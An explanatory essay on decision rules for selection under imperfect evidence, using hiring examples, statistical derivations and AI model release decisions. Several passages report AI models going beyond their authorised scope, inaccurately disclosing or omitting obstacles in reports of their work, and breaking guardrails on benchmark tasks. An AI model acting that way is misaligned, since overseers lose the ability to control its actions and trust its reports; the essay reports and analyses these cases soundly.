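# Composite scores, hurdles and holistic judgement: decision rules for admitting or releasing candidates on imperfect evidence

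## Selection with imperfect indicators: the terms and the two errors

Selection means deciding which candidates to let through before anyone can see how they will turn out. A university admits students who have not yet sat any of its examinations. A drug regulator approves a medicine before most of its eventual patients have taken it, and an employer hires someone after a few hours' acquaintance. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models face the same problem when they decide whether to release a new one. They all have to reach a yes or a no from evidence that is informative but sometimes wrong. They can combine the evidence into one score, require a pass on every test, or have people read the whole file and decide. All three methods lead to mistakes, but they differ in which mistakes occur and how often.

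### A manager and a model

The *candidate* is the person, product or AI model that someone must decide about. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) works through the choice of a middle manager. In its example, an employer gives each applicant a cognitive ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a biodata form (scored questions about the applicant's past) and a structured interview, and puts every result on a scale from 1 to 5. These four results are *indicators*, observed signs of how well the applicant would do the job. The *criterion* is the later outcome the indicators are meant to predict, here job performance. The tutorial makes naming the criterion the first step because employers often skip it. An employer who wants a friendly colleague as well as good work has a different criterion from one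 who wants only good work.

*Validity* is the correlation between an indicator, or a combination of indicators, and the criterion. A validity of 0 means the indicator has no linear relationship with the criterion, and a validity of 1 means it predicts the criterion perfectly.

The same terms fit a release decision, though less well. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model did better than its predecessors on another indicator, which Jain called laziness, meaning slackening when a task meets resistance. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen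 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

Here the criterion is how the model behaves when people use it, over tasks that nobody can list in advance. A test measures behaviour only in the situations that the evaluators chose, as Exame pointed out in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), reporting on OpenAI's later models. An employer can compare last year's managers' interview ratings with how they performed, but a developer has few past releases to compare, and each new model differs from the last.

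A candidate is *fit* if it would be acceptable once let through, and *unfit* otherwise. The decider cannot see fitness directly and so can make two errors. A *false acceptance* is letting through an unfit candidate, such as an incompetent manager or a model that goes beyond its instructions. A *false rejection* is turning away a fit candidate.

One of the two errors is much easier to detect than the other. An employer notices a bad manager sooner or later, but never hears about the rejected applicant who would have done well, because that person goes to work somewhere else. Meijer and colleagues observe that feedback in personnel selection is often absent, delayed or incomplete. Feedback is also missing in the Astra case. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it had held GPT-6.1 back, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model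 After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay is easy to measure, but no one can tell from the public record whether GPT-6.1 would have served its users acceptably, because the public never used it.

The criterion can also change as a candidate moves from one stage to the next. Bechtoldt (1951) noted that when selection recurs, the outcome at an intermediate stage can serve as a predictor for a later one, and reserved the term "ultimate" criterion for the final measure of success. A trainee's course results, for example, are the criterion for admission to the course and an indicator for the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model's behaviour during internal deployment can likewise be both the criterion for the decision to deploy it internally and an indicator for the decision to deploy it externally.

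### How many indicators, and what combines them

Choosing a selection method means deciding how many indicators to collect and, separately, whether a formula, a set of cutoffs or a person will combine them. People often confuse these two decisions by framing the choice as "holistic review" against "a single score". A formula can use twenty indicators, and a committee with a thick file can be swayed by just one, such as a lively interview.

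Meijer and colleagues insist on this distinction. They call judgement holistic when someone combines the information in their head, even if they can give careful reasons afterwards, and mechanical when the information is combined by a rule, whatever kind of information it is. An interviewer's rating has a subjective element, but it can still go into a formula as a number. A college that cares about hardship or service to the community can score both and add them in. Wanting to consider more information about a candidate is therefore not, by itself, a reason to combine that information by intuition.

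There are three main families of rule:

- A *compensatory rule* adds the indicators into one composite score, so that strength on one offsets weakness on another.
- A *multiple-hurdle rule* requires a pass on every test, together or in sequence; the typing test that clerical applicants must pass, an example from Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, is one such hurdle, and a *veto* is any single requirement whose failure no other strength can offset.
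- *Holistic judgement* leaves the combining to a person or a committee, without a fixed formula.

The same files can produce different decisions under each. Meijer and colleagues invented five applicants for their managerial post and gave each of them four scores, plus an overall impression of the kind a decision maker might form:

| Applicant | Ability | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Interview | Sum | Overall impression |
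|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 2.5 |

An employer who accepts anyone whose scores sum to at least 13 takes applicants 1, 2, 4 and 5. An employer who instead requires at least 3 on every indicator rejects applicant 2 for conscientiousness and applicant 4 for the interview, leaving only 1 and 5. An employer who goes by overall impression prefers 2 and 3, although applicant 3 has the lowest sum of all. Because these numbers are made up, we can't tell from them which employer is right, but the example shows that the choice depends on the decision rule as well as the indicators.

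Release decisions draw on many more indicators than four. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier model in the series, has separate chapters on topics including robustness to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), health, hallucinations, alignment and the ease of monitoring the model. It is less clear how OpenAI combines such results. The company has described its published evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, but this description does not specify the other parts or their weights.

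The Astra decisions do not show which rule OpenAI uses either. Holding GPT-6.1 back looks like a veto, since the gain on laziness did not make up for the shortfall on scope and reporting. Yet Jain also spoke of a trade-off between the two, which suggests a compensatory rule or a committee balancing them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI still released it. What the company has said is consistent with honest reporting being a hurdle that GPT-6.2 cleared by a smaller margin, one weighted factor among several, or a matter for case-by-case judgement.

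### One test and a thousand candidates

To illustrate the two errors, suppose that 1,000 candidates apply, of whom 800 are fit and 200 unfit. The *base rate*, the share of candidates who are unfit before testing, is 20%. Three tests are available, and each passes 90% of the fit candidates and 30% of the unfit ones. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

With one test alone, and a rule that accepts whoever passes it, the results are:

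| | Pass, accepted | Fail, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Unfit | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The test accepts 780 candidates, 60 of them unfit, and rejects 220, of whom 80, more than a third, are fit. The unfit share falls from 20% of all candidates to just under 8% of those accepted. When most candidates are fit, even a test that accepts nine in ten fit candidates wrongly rejects a large number.

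This test is more accurate than most, with a correlation of about .58 between passing it and being fit. How much the second and third tests add depends on the rule used to combine them and on whether the tests give wrong results for the same candidates.

### When a pass is enough

Whether 60 false acceptances and 80 false rejections are a good result depends on how serious each kind of error is. The *cost ratio* is the cost of one false acceptance divided by the cost of one false rejection. A short derivation gives a decision rule based on this ratio.

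Let p be the probability that a candidate is fit, given everything the decider has seen. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Accepting goes wrong only if the candidate is unfit, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Rejecting goes wrong only if the candidate is fit, so its expected cost is p × R. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

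(1 − p) × A < p × R,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × R gives

p / (1 − p) > A / R.

The left-hand side is the odds that the candidate is fit, and the right-hand side is the cost ratio. The decider should therefore accept when the odds exceed the cost ratio and reject when they fall below it.

Before any test, the odds that a candidate in the example is fit are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. A fit candidate is three times as likely to pass as an unfit one (90% against 30%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 3, to 12 to 1. This matches the 720 fit and 60 unfit candidates in the accepted column. An unfit candidate is seven times as likely to fail as a fit one (70% against 10%), so a fail divides the odds by 7, to 80 to 140, or about 0.57 to 1.

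The test is worth using when the cost ratio is between these two numbers, 0.57 and 12. In that range, the decider should accept those who pass and reject those who fail. Below 0.57, false acceptances cost so little that even candidates who fail should be accepted, so the test changes nothing. Above 12, a single pass is not enough to justify acceptance. At a cost ratio of 20, for example, following the test costs 60 × 20 + 80 = 1,280 units, where one unit is the cost of a false rejection, while rejecting everyone costs only 800. The decider should then reject everyone or find further evidence that lifts the odds above 20. The test saves the most at a cost ratio of 4, where following it costs 320 units and either accepting or rejecting everyone costs 800.

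The rule makes the simplifying assumption that all unfit candidates are equally harmful. If a few could do enormous damage, they will dominate the average, A, and estimates of it will be poor. The rule also assumes that the decider can accept any number of candidates. An employer with ten vacancies fills them from the highest odds downwards and uses the cost ratio only to decide whether to leave some vacant. Finally, the rule needs a figure for the cost of rejection, which is smaller when the candidate can come back improved. A two-month delay harms a developer less than permanently losing a model, and that difference alone raises the cost ratio and the standard of evidence.

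An AI release poses a further difficulty because there is one model, not a pool of 1,000. Here p is a degree of belief based on whatever comparable models the developer can point to. The inequality still holds for such a p, but it can't be used to find p or to decide whose losses to count when the developer gains from a release and strangers bear part of the harm.

### Moving the cutoff

Most tests yield a score, and someone has to choose the pass mark. Raising it removes some unfit candidates from the accepted group, which reduces false acceptances, but it also removes some fit ones, which increases false rejections. Lowering it does the reverse. Accepting all 1,000 candidates in the example produces 200 false acceptances and no false rejections, while accepting none produces 800 false rejections and no false acceptances.

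The classic treatment of these quantities is Taylor and Russell (1939), *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*. They were responding to pessimism among users of employment tests. Such tests usually had validities between .20 and .50, and on the customary index of efficiency, a validity of .50 scored only 13% of a perfect one. Taylor and Russell argued that a test's value also depends on the share of people who are satisfactory and on the *selection ratio*, the share of applicants whom the employer takes. (Later editions of their tables, such as O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, use "base rate" for the satisfactory share, the reverse of the sense given above.) If half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the employer takes the top 30% on a test with a validity of .50, 74% of those hired will be satisfactory, compared with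 50% without a test. If the employer takes only the top 10%, the figure rises to 84%.

That measure of success covers only the people hired. Hiring the top tenth of 1,000 applicants yields 84 satisfactory employees and turns away 416 satisfactory applicants, who are left out of the 84%. But both errors can be calculated from the tables. The counts below come from Taylor and Russell's table for a pool in which 80% are satisfactory, as in the example, converted to 1,000 candidates. They may be off by a few because Taylor and Russell rounded to whole percentages.

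| Accepted | False acceptances, validity .40 | False rejections, validity .40 | False acceptances, validity .80 | False rejections, validity .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55 | 355 | 10 | 310 |
| 700 | 98 | 198 | 42 | 142 |
| 800 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 72 |
| 900 | 153 | 53 | 117 | 17 |

Down the table, a more lenient cutoff produces fewer false rejections and more false acceptances at either level of validity. The best cutoff depends on how bad one error is relative to the other. With a validity of .40 and equally bad errors, accepting 900 is the best of the four rows; if a false acceptance is ten times as bad, accepting 500 is. Across the table, the more valid test makes fewer errors of both kinds for the same number accepted, and no cutoff on the weaker test can match it on both. With 800 places, a lottery would produce 160 of each error, a test of validity .40 produces 120, and a test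 of validity .80 produces 72.

Taylor and Russell assumed that applicants resemble the present employees, on whom the employer measured the test's validity. An employer who fills the same post every year can check whether that assumption still holds. A developer who reuses a test from older models on a more capable one makes the same assumption with much less support, and the test may not be as valid for the new model.

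## Adding indicators into one score

A compensatory rule can give each indicator its own weight or simply add the scores without weights. Delivery room staff have used the simpler method for decades. They give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour), and the total is the Apgar score, which Meijer and colleagues cite as a famous success for combining information by rule. Adding is the correct way to combine evidence if the tests' errors are independent of one another and fitness is a single quality that every test measures with some error.

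### Why evidence adds up

In the example of 1,000 candidates, a pass on one test multiplied the odds of fitness by 3 and a fail divided them by 7. Any result multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result for a fit candidate divided by its probability for an unfit one.

Suppose that every candidate takes all three tests and that the tests err independently. Among fit candidates, those who fail one test are then no more likely than the rest to fail another, and the same holds among unfit candidates. A fit candidate passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and an unfit one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Dividing 0.729 by 0.027 gives 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3. In other words, the likelihood ratios of the separate results (L₁, L₂ and L₃) multiply:

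odds after testing = odds before testing × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln L₁ + ln L₂ + ln L₃.

A candidate's total starts at 1.39, the natural logarithm of the initial odds of 4 to 1. Each pass adds 1.10, the logarithm of 3, and each fail subtracts 1.95, because the logarithm of 1/7 is −1.95.

| Tests passed | Total (log odds) | Odds of being fit | Fit candidates | Unfit candidates |
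|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.68 | 108 to 1 | 583 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 5.1 to 1 | 194 | 38 |
| 1 | −1.41 | 0.24 to 1 | 22 | 88 |
| 0 | −4.45 | 0.01 to 1 | 1 | 69 |

The decider now accepts a candidate when the total exceeds the logarithm of the cost ratio, which is equivalent to accepting when the odds exceed the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 4, this means accepting anyone with at least two passes. That lets in 43 unfit candidates and turns away 22 fit ones, at a cost of 195 units, compared with 320 for a single test. At a cost ratio of 20, where a single test was useless, three passes are enough for acceptance, and the cost falls from 800 units to about 325. At any cost ratio between 5.1 and 108, only candidates with three passes are accepted, so adding leads to the same decisions as requiring a pass on every test.

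Counting passes is enough here because the three tests are equally accurate. On each of them, a pass scores 3.04 more than a fail. A weaker test, which passes 60% of the fit and 40% of the unfit, would add 0.41 for a pass and subtract 0.41 for a fail. The difference is 0.81, so this test should get little more than a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

If the independence assumption fails and the tests tend to be wrong about the same candidates, the sum counts one mistake several times, and odds of 108 to 1 are far too extreme.

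### From passes to graded scores

A pass mark throws information away, because a candidate who scrapes through counts the same as one with full marks. The derivation also works on the scores themselves. Suppose that fit candidates average m₁ on a test and unfit ones m₀, and that scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation s. For a candidate who scores x,

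ln L = [(x − m₀)² − (x − m₁)²] / 2s² = [(m₁ − m₀) / s²] × [x − (m₀ + m₁)/2].

The x² terms cancel and leave a straight line. Every extra point on the test is worth the same amount, (m₁ − m₀)/s², wherever it falls on the scale, so a weighted sum of scores is exact. The weight grows with the gap between the two groups' means and shrinks with the spread of scores within each group. If one group's scores spread more widely than the other's, the x² terms no longer cancel and a weighted sum is an approximation.

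Often the criterion is itself a matter of degree, as job performance is. The useful quantity is then the composite's validity. Put every indicator on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let wᵢ be the weight on indicator i, rᵢ its validity, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between indicators i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same. Then

composite validity = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / √(sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all i and j).

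Valid indicators raise the numerator. Indicators that overlap with one another raise the denominator, which lowers the result.

personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to a software package for studying hiring methods, applies this formula to the same four indicators as in the middle-manager example. The inputs are illustrative. They follow the general pattern of published research but reproduce no particular study.

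| | Ability | Interview | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | .31 | .03 | .37 | .37 |
| Interview | .31 | 1 | .13 | .16 | .35 |
| Conscientiousness | .03 | .13 | 1 | .51 | .16 |
| Biodata | .37 | .16 | .51 | 1 | .23 |

With equal weights, the numerator is the sum of the validities, 1.11. Under the square root is the sum of all sixteen correlations, 7.02, whose root is 2.65. The composite validity is 1.11 / 2.65 = .42. Without any overlap between the indicators it would have been .555. The same formula gives the results of other choices:

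| Composite | Validity |
|---|---|
| Ability alone | .37 |
| Ability and biodata, equal weights | .36 |
| Ability and interview, equal weights | .44 |
| All four, equal weights | .42 |
| All four, each weighted by its validity | .45 |
| All four, regression weights | .46 |

Regression finds the weights that make the correlation as high as possible. Here they are .28 for ability, .24 for the interview, .10 for conscientiousness and .04 for biodata. Biodata gets almost no weight despite its validity of .23, because it overlaps so much with ability and conscientiousness.

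If an employer takes the top fifth of applicants, those hired on ability alone will perform on average 0.52 standard deviations above the whole pool. Weighting all the indicators equally raises this to 0.59, and using regression weights raises it to 0.65. About half the gain over the single best test comes from adding the scores together, and half from getting the weights right. An employer who drops the two weakest indicators and adds the other two equally gets most of the gain from regression weights without running a regression.

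### Why crude weights do nearly as well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) called a weighted sum proper if its weights are optimal for the data, and improper if someone chooses them by intuition, draws them at random or makes them all equal. He and Corrigan had compared such sums on several data sets. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set, fixing only the signs so that every indicator counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between each kind of sum and the criterion.

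| What the sum predicted | Cases and indicators | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 861 and 11 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 90 and 10 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 111 and 3 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
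| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | not given, and 3 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

For both groups of students, equal weights predicted new cases better than regression weights did. Equal weights also did surprisingly well on the ellipses. The experimenters had computed each ellipse's value from products of its features, yet a plain sum of the features still correlated .97 with that value. The exception was the psychiatric patients, for whom regression weights did much better (.46, against .34 for equal weights).

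Sample size probably explains part of the difference. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per indicator before its weights beat equal ones on new data. The psychiatric data had 78 cases per indicator, and the Illinois data had nine. The Oregon researchers fitted the weights on half the students, about 18 per indicator, which is within that range. By the same estimate, an AI developer combining ten evaluation results would need 150 to 200 past releases with known outcomes. A sum with equal weights needs no past outcomes. Dawes recommended it even for criteria that nobody can yet measure, provided the decision-maker knows whether each indicator counts for or against a candidate.

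Crude weights work partly because different weighted sums of the same indicators tend to correlate highly. If two indicators, X and Y, are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80, even though they reverse the indicators' relative importance. If X and Y correlate .50, the two sums correlate .93. Validity therefore changes little when the weights are somewhat different from the best ones, which decision theorists call a flat maximum.

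Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, put a number on the loss. If the correct weight on a standardised indicator is b and the decider uses a instead, the share of the criterion's variance that the prediction explains falls by (b − a)². Using .8 where .9 is correct costs 1% of the variance. With k uncorrelated indicators the losses add up. Wainer supposed that the correct weights could lie anywhere between .25 and .75, all values being equally likely, and that the decider uses .5 throughout. The average of (b − .5)² over that range is 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48, or about 6% of the variance for three indicators. (The published figure is k/96, because the integral in the proof leaves out a division by the length of the interval, one half.)

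The corrected loss is still modest, but the theorem applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Four uncorrelated indicators with correct weights of .5 would already explain all of the variance, so the theorem's assumptions can't hold for a long list of independent tests.

Wainer also explained that regression weights do worse on new samples because regression fits chance patterns in the original sample as well as real ones. A few unusual cases can also change the weights a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems, since they are not estimated from the sample. He concluded that unequal weights are very rarely needed for prediction, though he acknowledged that Bert Green, whose work he had drawn on, had warned him against so extreme a position. Meijer and colleagues, more cautiously, recommend equal weights mainly when the sample is no larger than about 200 and the optimal weights would be similar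 to one another.

### When one indicator is enough

Adding a valid indicator can make a composite worse. In the hiring example, ability alone has a validity of .37, but ability plus biodata, equally weighted, has only .36. The formula shows why. Let r₁ be the validity of the better indicator, r₂ that of the weaker one, and c the correlation between them. The equal-weight composite beats the better indicator only if

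r₂ > r₁ × (√(2 + 2c) − 1).

If the two are uncorrelated, the weaker one needs at least 41% of the validity of the better one to be worth adding. If they correlate at .37, as ability and biodata do, it needs 66%. Here that means a validity of .24, and biodata falls just short at .23. The interview's validity is .35, well above its own minimum of .23. An indicator may therefore not be worth adding, either because it is too noisy or because it mostly repeats what another one measures. Regression would handle both problems by giving the indicator a small weight, but a decision-maker without the data for regression is better off leaving it out.

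Dawes mentions a case in which one financial ratio predicted bankruptcy about as well as several combined. Libby asked loan officers to identify, from five ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the firms (80%) correctly. Linear models in two other studies of the same task classified about 78% of new cases correctly. The two-point gap could easily be luck, but the models' additional ratios can't have helped much.

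In *Regions of rationality*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) studied the question more systematically with 20 artificial populations, each with three or five indicators. The populations differed in how noisy the criterion was and how much the indicators overlapped. They repeatedly drew 40 cases, fitted regression weights on half of them, and counted how often each method picked the best of two, three or four candidates from the other half. When the indicators overlapped heavily, the single best indicator did about as well as regression, and both did better than equal weights. With five indicators and little overlap, equal weights did best. When the criterion was very noisy, every method did poorly and the choice between them hardly mattered.

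With only 20 cases for up to five indicators, regression did better here than would be expected from the estimate of 15 to 20 cases per indicator. One possible reason is that the artificial scores followed a normal distribution and so included few of the unusual cases that distort regression weights in real data. The single-indicator method also had an advantage, because Hogarth and Karelaia specified which indicator was best. They report that in later simulations, misidentifying the best indicator reduced the method's performance only slightly.

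### Rankings that depend on the scale

Scores on different scales can't simply be added. Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school, one with 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants at the time had GRE scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant has the higher raw total, 753.3 to 683.7, because differences in grade average are tiny compared with differences in GRE score. If the university rescales each score from 0 to 1 within its range before adding, the second applicant has the higher total, 1.30 to 1.13.

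If the range used for conversion depends on who applies, a new applicant can reverse the order of two others. Suppose one more person applies, with a grade average of 2.0, and the university stretches the grade scale to run from 2.0 to 4.0. The difference between 3.3 and 3.7 now counts for half as much, and the first applicant wins by 1.48 to 1.45, although neither applicant's file has changed. A university can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, for example by using data from several years of applicants.

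Changing the weights can have the same effect. Among the five applicants for the managerial post, applicant 4 led applicant 2 by 13.5 to 13 with equal weights. When Meijer and colleagues doubled the weights on ability and the interview, applicant 2 led by 20.5 to 19.5. A flat maximum means that two sets of weights are about equally accurate across many candidates, but they can still rank individual candidates differently, so near the cutoff the choice of weights can decide who gets in.

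The same thing happens in the Intelligence Index, which AI companies and their customers follow closely. It is a weighted average of AI models' results on about ten tests. On 6 August its publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), listed Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. In a new version on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder tests, doubled the weight on tests with private content to 40%, and ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Version 4.3 changed two tests that together carried 15% of the weight, and Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 53. Opus 5's score was now 51, down from 63 in August.

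That last revision changed the components but not the category weights, though the tie also depends on the weights. Fable 5.1 does better on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and Astra does better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Each test counts for 10%, so moving weight from SciCode to Terminal-Bench would favour Astra. Artificial Analysis has since changed the category weights too, from a mixture of 20% and 30% to 25% each. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a gallery of models, shows the scores from before and after that revision side by side and lets readers choose which to rank by.

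### Weights as value judgements

Data could in principle settle some of these choices, because they are about accuracy, but others depend on what the decider wants. In version 4.3 of the index, for example, Artificial Analysis gave 10% of the weight to answering factual questions correctly and 5% to not making up answers. A hospital might well prefer to swap those weights, and data on the models could not prove it wrong.

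Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the aims, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

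Equal weights were a workable compromise in Denver, but they were not neutral. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the sum in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once. A single rating for harm would have given stopping power more weight. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet whatever the weights. Choosing among those eight required a policy decision about how much injury to accept for more stopping power.

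In hiring, the indicators with the highest validity also tend to produce the largest differences between demographic groups. personnelSelectionUtility illustrates this trade-off with invented figures for six sets of weights. The most valid set has a validity of .56, but it leads to one group being hired at 65% of the other's rate. Another set has a validity of .54 and raises that figure to 80%, the threshold in American federal guidelines. An employer who asks a statistician for the "best" weights gets the first set without having discussed whether the extra .02 of validity justifies the larger gap in hiring rates.

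### Defects that other strengths can hide

The most serious failure of a compensatory rule is that enough strengths can outweigh a defect that should disqualify a candidate. The Intelligence Index includes a test called AutomationBench-AA, in which an AI model carries out office tasks and scores zero on any task where it breaks a guardrail (a limit on what it may do). This is a strict veto within each task, but the whole test counts for 5% of the index. Astra scored 68.5% on the test, so a model identical to Astra except that it broke a guardrail on all 657 tasks would lose only 3.4 points on the index. It would score just under 50, still ahead of Muse Spark 1.3, which is fifth with 48. Artificial Analysis designed the index to compare abilities, not to approve releases, and using it as a release rule would mean approving that model ahead of Muse Spark.

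A larger weight on the guardrail test would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the additive rule rests on the assumption that fitness is a single quality. Suppose a fit candidate must be both skilled and trustworthy. Ten tests measure only skill and three measure only trustworthiness, all with the accuracy of the tests in the example. Before testing, the odds that a candidate is trustworthy are 4 to 1. One candidate passes all ten skill tests but only one of the three trust tests. Adding all thirteen results as if they measured one quality gives odds of more than 14,000 to 1 that the candidate is fit. But on the trust tests alone, the odds that the candidate is trustworthy are 0.24 to 1, a probability of about 20%. The candidate can't be more likely to be fit than to be trustworthy, however many skill tests they pass.

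The sum fails here because candidates are now unfit for different reasons. Some lack skill and others can't be trusted, and one who can't be trusted may pass every skill test. The derivation required test results to be independent among unfit candidates, and here they are not. Adding is still the right way to combine results within the three trust tests and within the ten skill tests, but it is an error to put both sets into the same total.

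## Requiring every test to be passed

If no amount of skill makes up for a lack of trustworthiness, assessors can require candidates to pass every test instead of adding up their scores. This multiple-hurdle rule rejects a fit candidate whenever any test wrongly fails them, which happens more often as the number of tests grows.

### One, two or three passes

Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 candidates are fit, and that each of three tests passes 90% of the fit and 30% of the unfit. The decision-maker can require at least one pass, at least two, or all three. If the tests err independently, a fit candidate passes all three with probability 0.729, as before, and at least two with probability 0.729 + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The probability of failing all three is 0.1³ = 0.001, so a fit candidate passes at least one with probability 0.999. Replacing 0.9 with 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.7 gives the probabilities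 for an unfit candidate.

| Passes required | Fit candidates lost | Unfit candidates admitted | False rejections | False acceptances | Cheapest at cost ratios of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 65.7% | 1 | 131 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 22 | 43 | 0.24 to 5.1 |
| All three | 27.1% | 2.7% | 217 | 5 | 5.1 to 108 |

Requiring candidates to pass two of three tests produces fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than using a single test. Requiring all three nearly eliminates false acceptances but rejects more than a quarter of fit candidates. Requiring ten out of ten would reject 65% of them. To reject only 10% of fit candidates over ten independent tests, each test would have to pass about 99% of them, so anyone who adds tests also has to make each one easier to pass.

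All three rules are cutoffs on the number of tests passed, which is a composite score when the tests are equally accurate. Hurdles and composites therefore differ only when passing other tests can't make up for failing a particular one, or when the tests give graded scores instead of a pass or fail.

Suppose a candidate must pass test A and at least one of B and C. A candidate who passes only B and C is rejected, even though two passes are enough if one of them is A. This rule rejects 10.9% of fit candidates and admits 15.3% of unfit ones. Both figures are weighted averages of the figures for requiring any two passes and for requiring all three, so one of those two rules does at least as well, however serious each kind of error is. If A measures the same quality as B and C, and no more accurately, making A compulsory gains nothing. It makes sense to do so when A detects a defect that B and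 C would miss.

Using graded scores makes a larger difference. Suppose scores on each test follow a normal curve, with the same spread among fit and unfit candidates, and the pass mark produces the 90% and 30% above. A decider who adds up the scores instead of counting passes can reject the same share of fit candidates while admitting far fewer unfit ones.

| Fit candidates lost | Unfit admitted, counting passes | Unfit admitted, adding scores |
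|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 21.6% (two of three) | 11.2% |
| 27.1% | 2.7% (all three) | 0.6% |

Requiring candidates to pass every test works poorly even with lower pass marks. If candidates must pass all three tests, but the marks are set low enough to reject only 2.8% of the fit ones, 35% of the unfit ones get in. Adding the scores is therefore better than setting a cutoff on each test when every test measures the same quality.

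### A requirement is not a cutoff

The case for hurdles looks stronger when fitness requires several qualities, but a rule that candidates must pass every test follows from this only if the tests make no errors. If a manager must be both competent and honest, it does not follow that a decider should reject anyone who scores below the mark on a fallible test of either quality. Lord (1962) showed this in *Cutting scores and errors of measurement*. He called the arguments for separate cutoffs "theoretically inapplicable" to fallible measures, and worked out how measurement error changes the shape of the region of scores in which a decider should accept candidates.

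A small invented case shows why. A candidate is fit only if two qualities both exceed 0. Each quality follows a standard normal curve among candidates (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the two are independent. Each test reports one quality plus random noise with a variance of 1, so half of the variation in scores is noise. The best estimate of a quality is therefore half the score, and the uncertainty that remains has a variance of one half. Dividing the estimate by its standard deviation gives

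probability that the quality exceeds 0 = Φ(score / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Because the qualities are independent, the probability that both exceed 0 is the product of the two.

| Candidate | Scores | Chance that each quality exceeds 0 | Chance that both do | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 and 0.5 | 64% and 64% | 41% | 1.0 |
| Ben | −0.1 and 3 | 47% and 98% | 46% | 2.9 |
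| Cal | −1.5 and 4 | 14% and 99.8% | 14% | 2.5 |

Ben is the most likely of the three to be fit. Separate cutoffs at 0 reject him because he falls a tenth of a point short on a test whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The same cutoffs admit someone who scores just above 0 on both tests, although that person's chance of being fit is only about 25%. Ranking by a plain sum wrongly puts Cal above Ada, who is nearly three times as likely to be fit.

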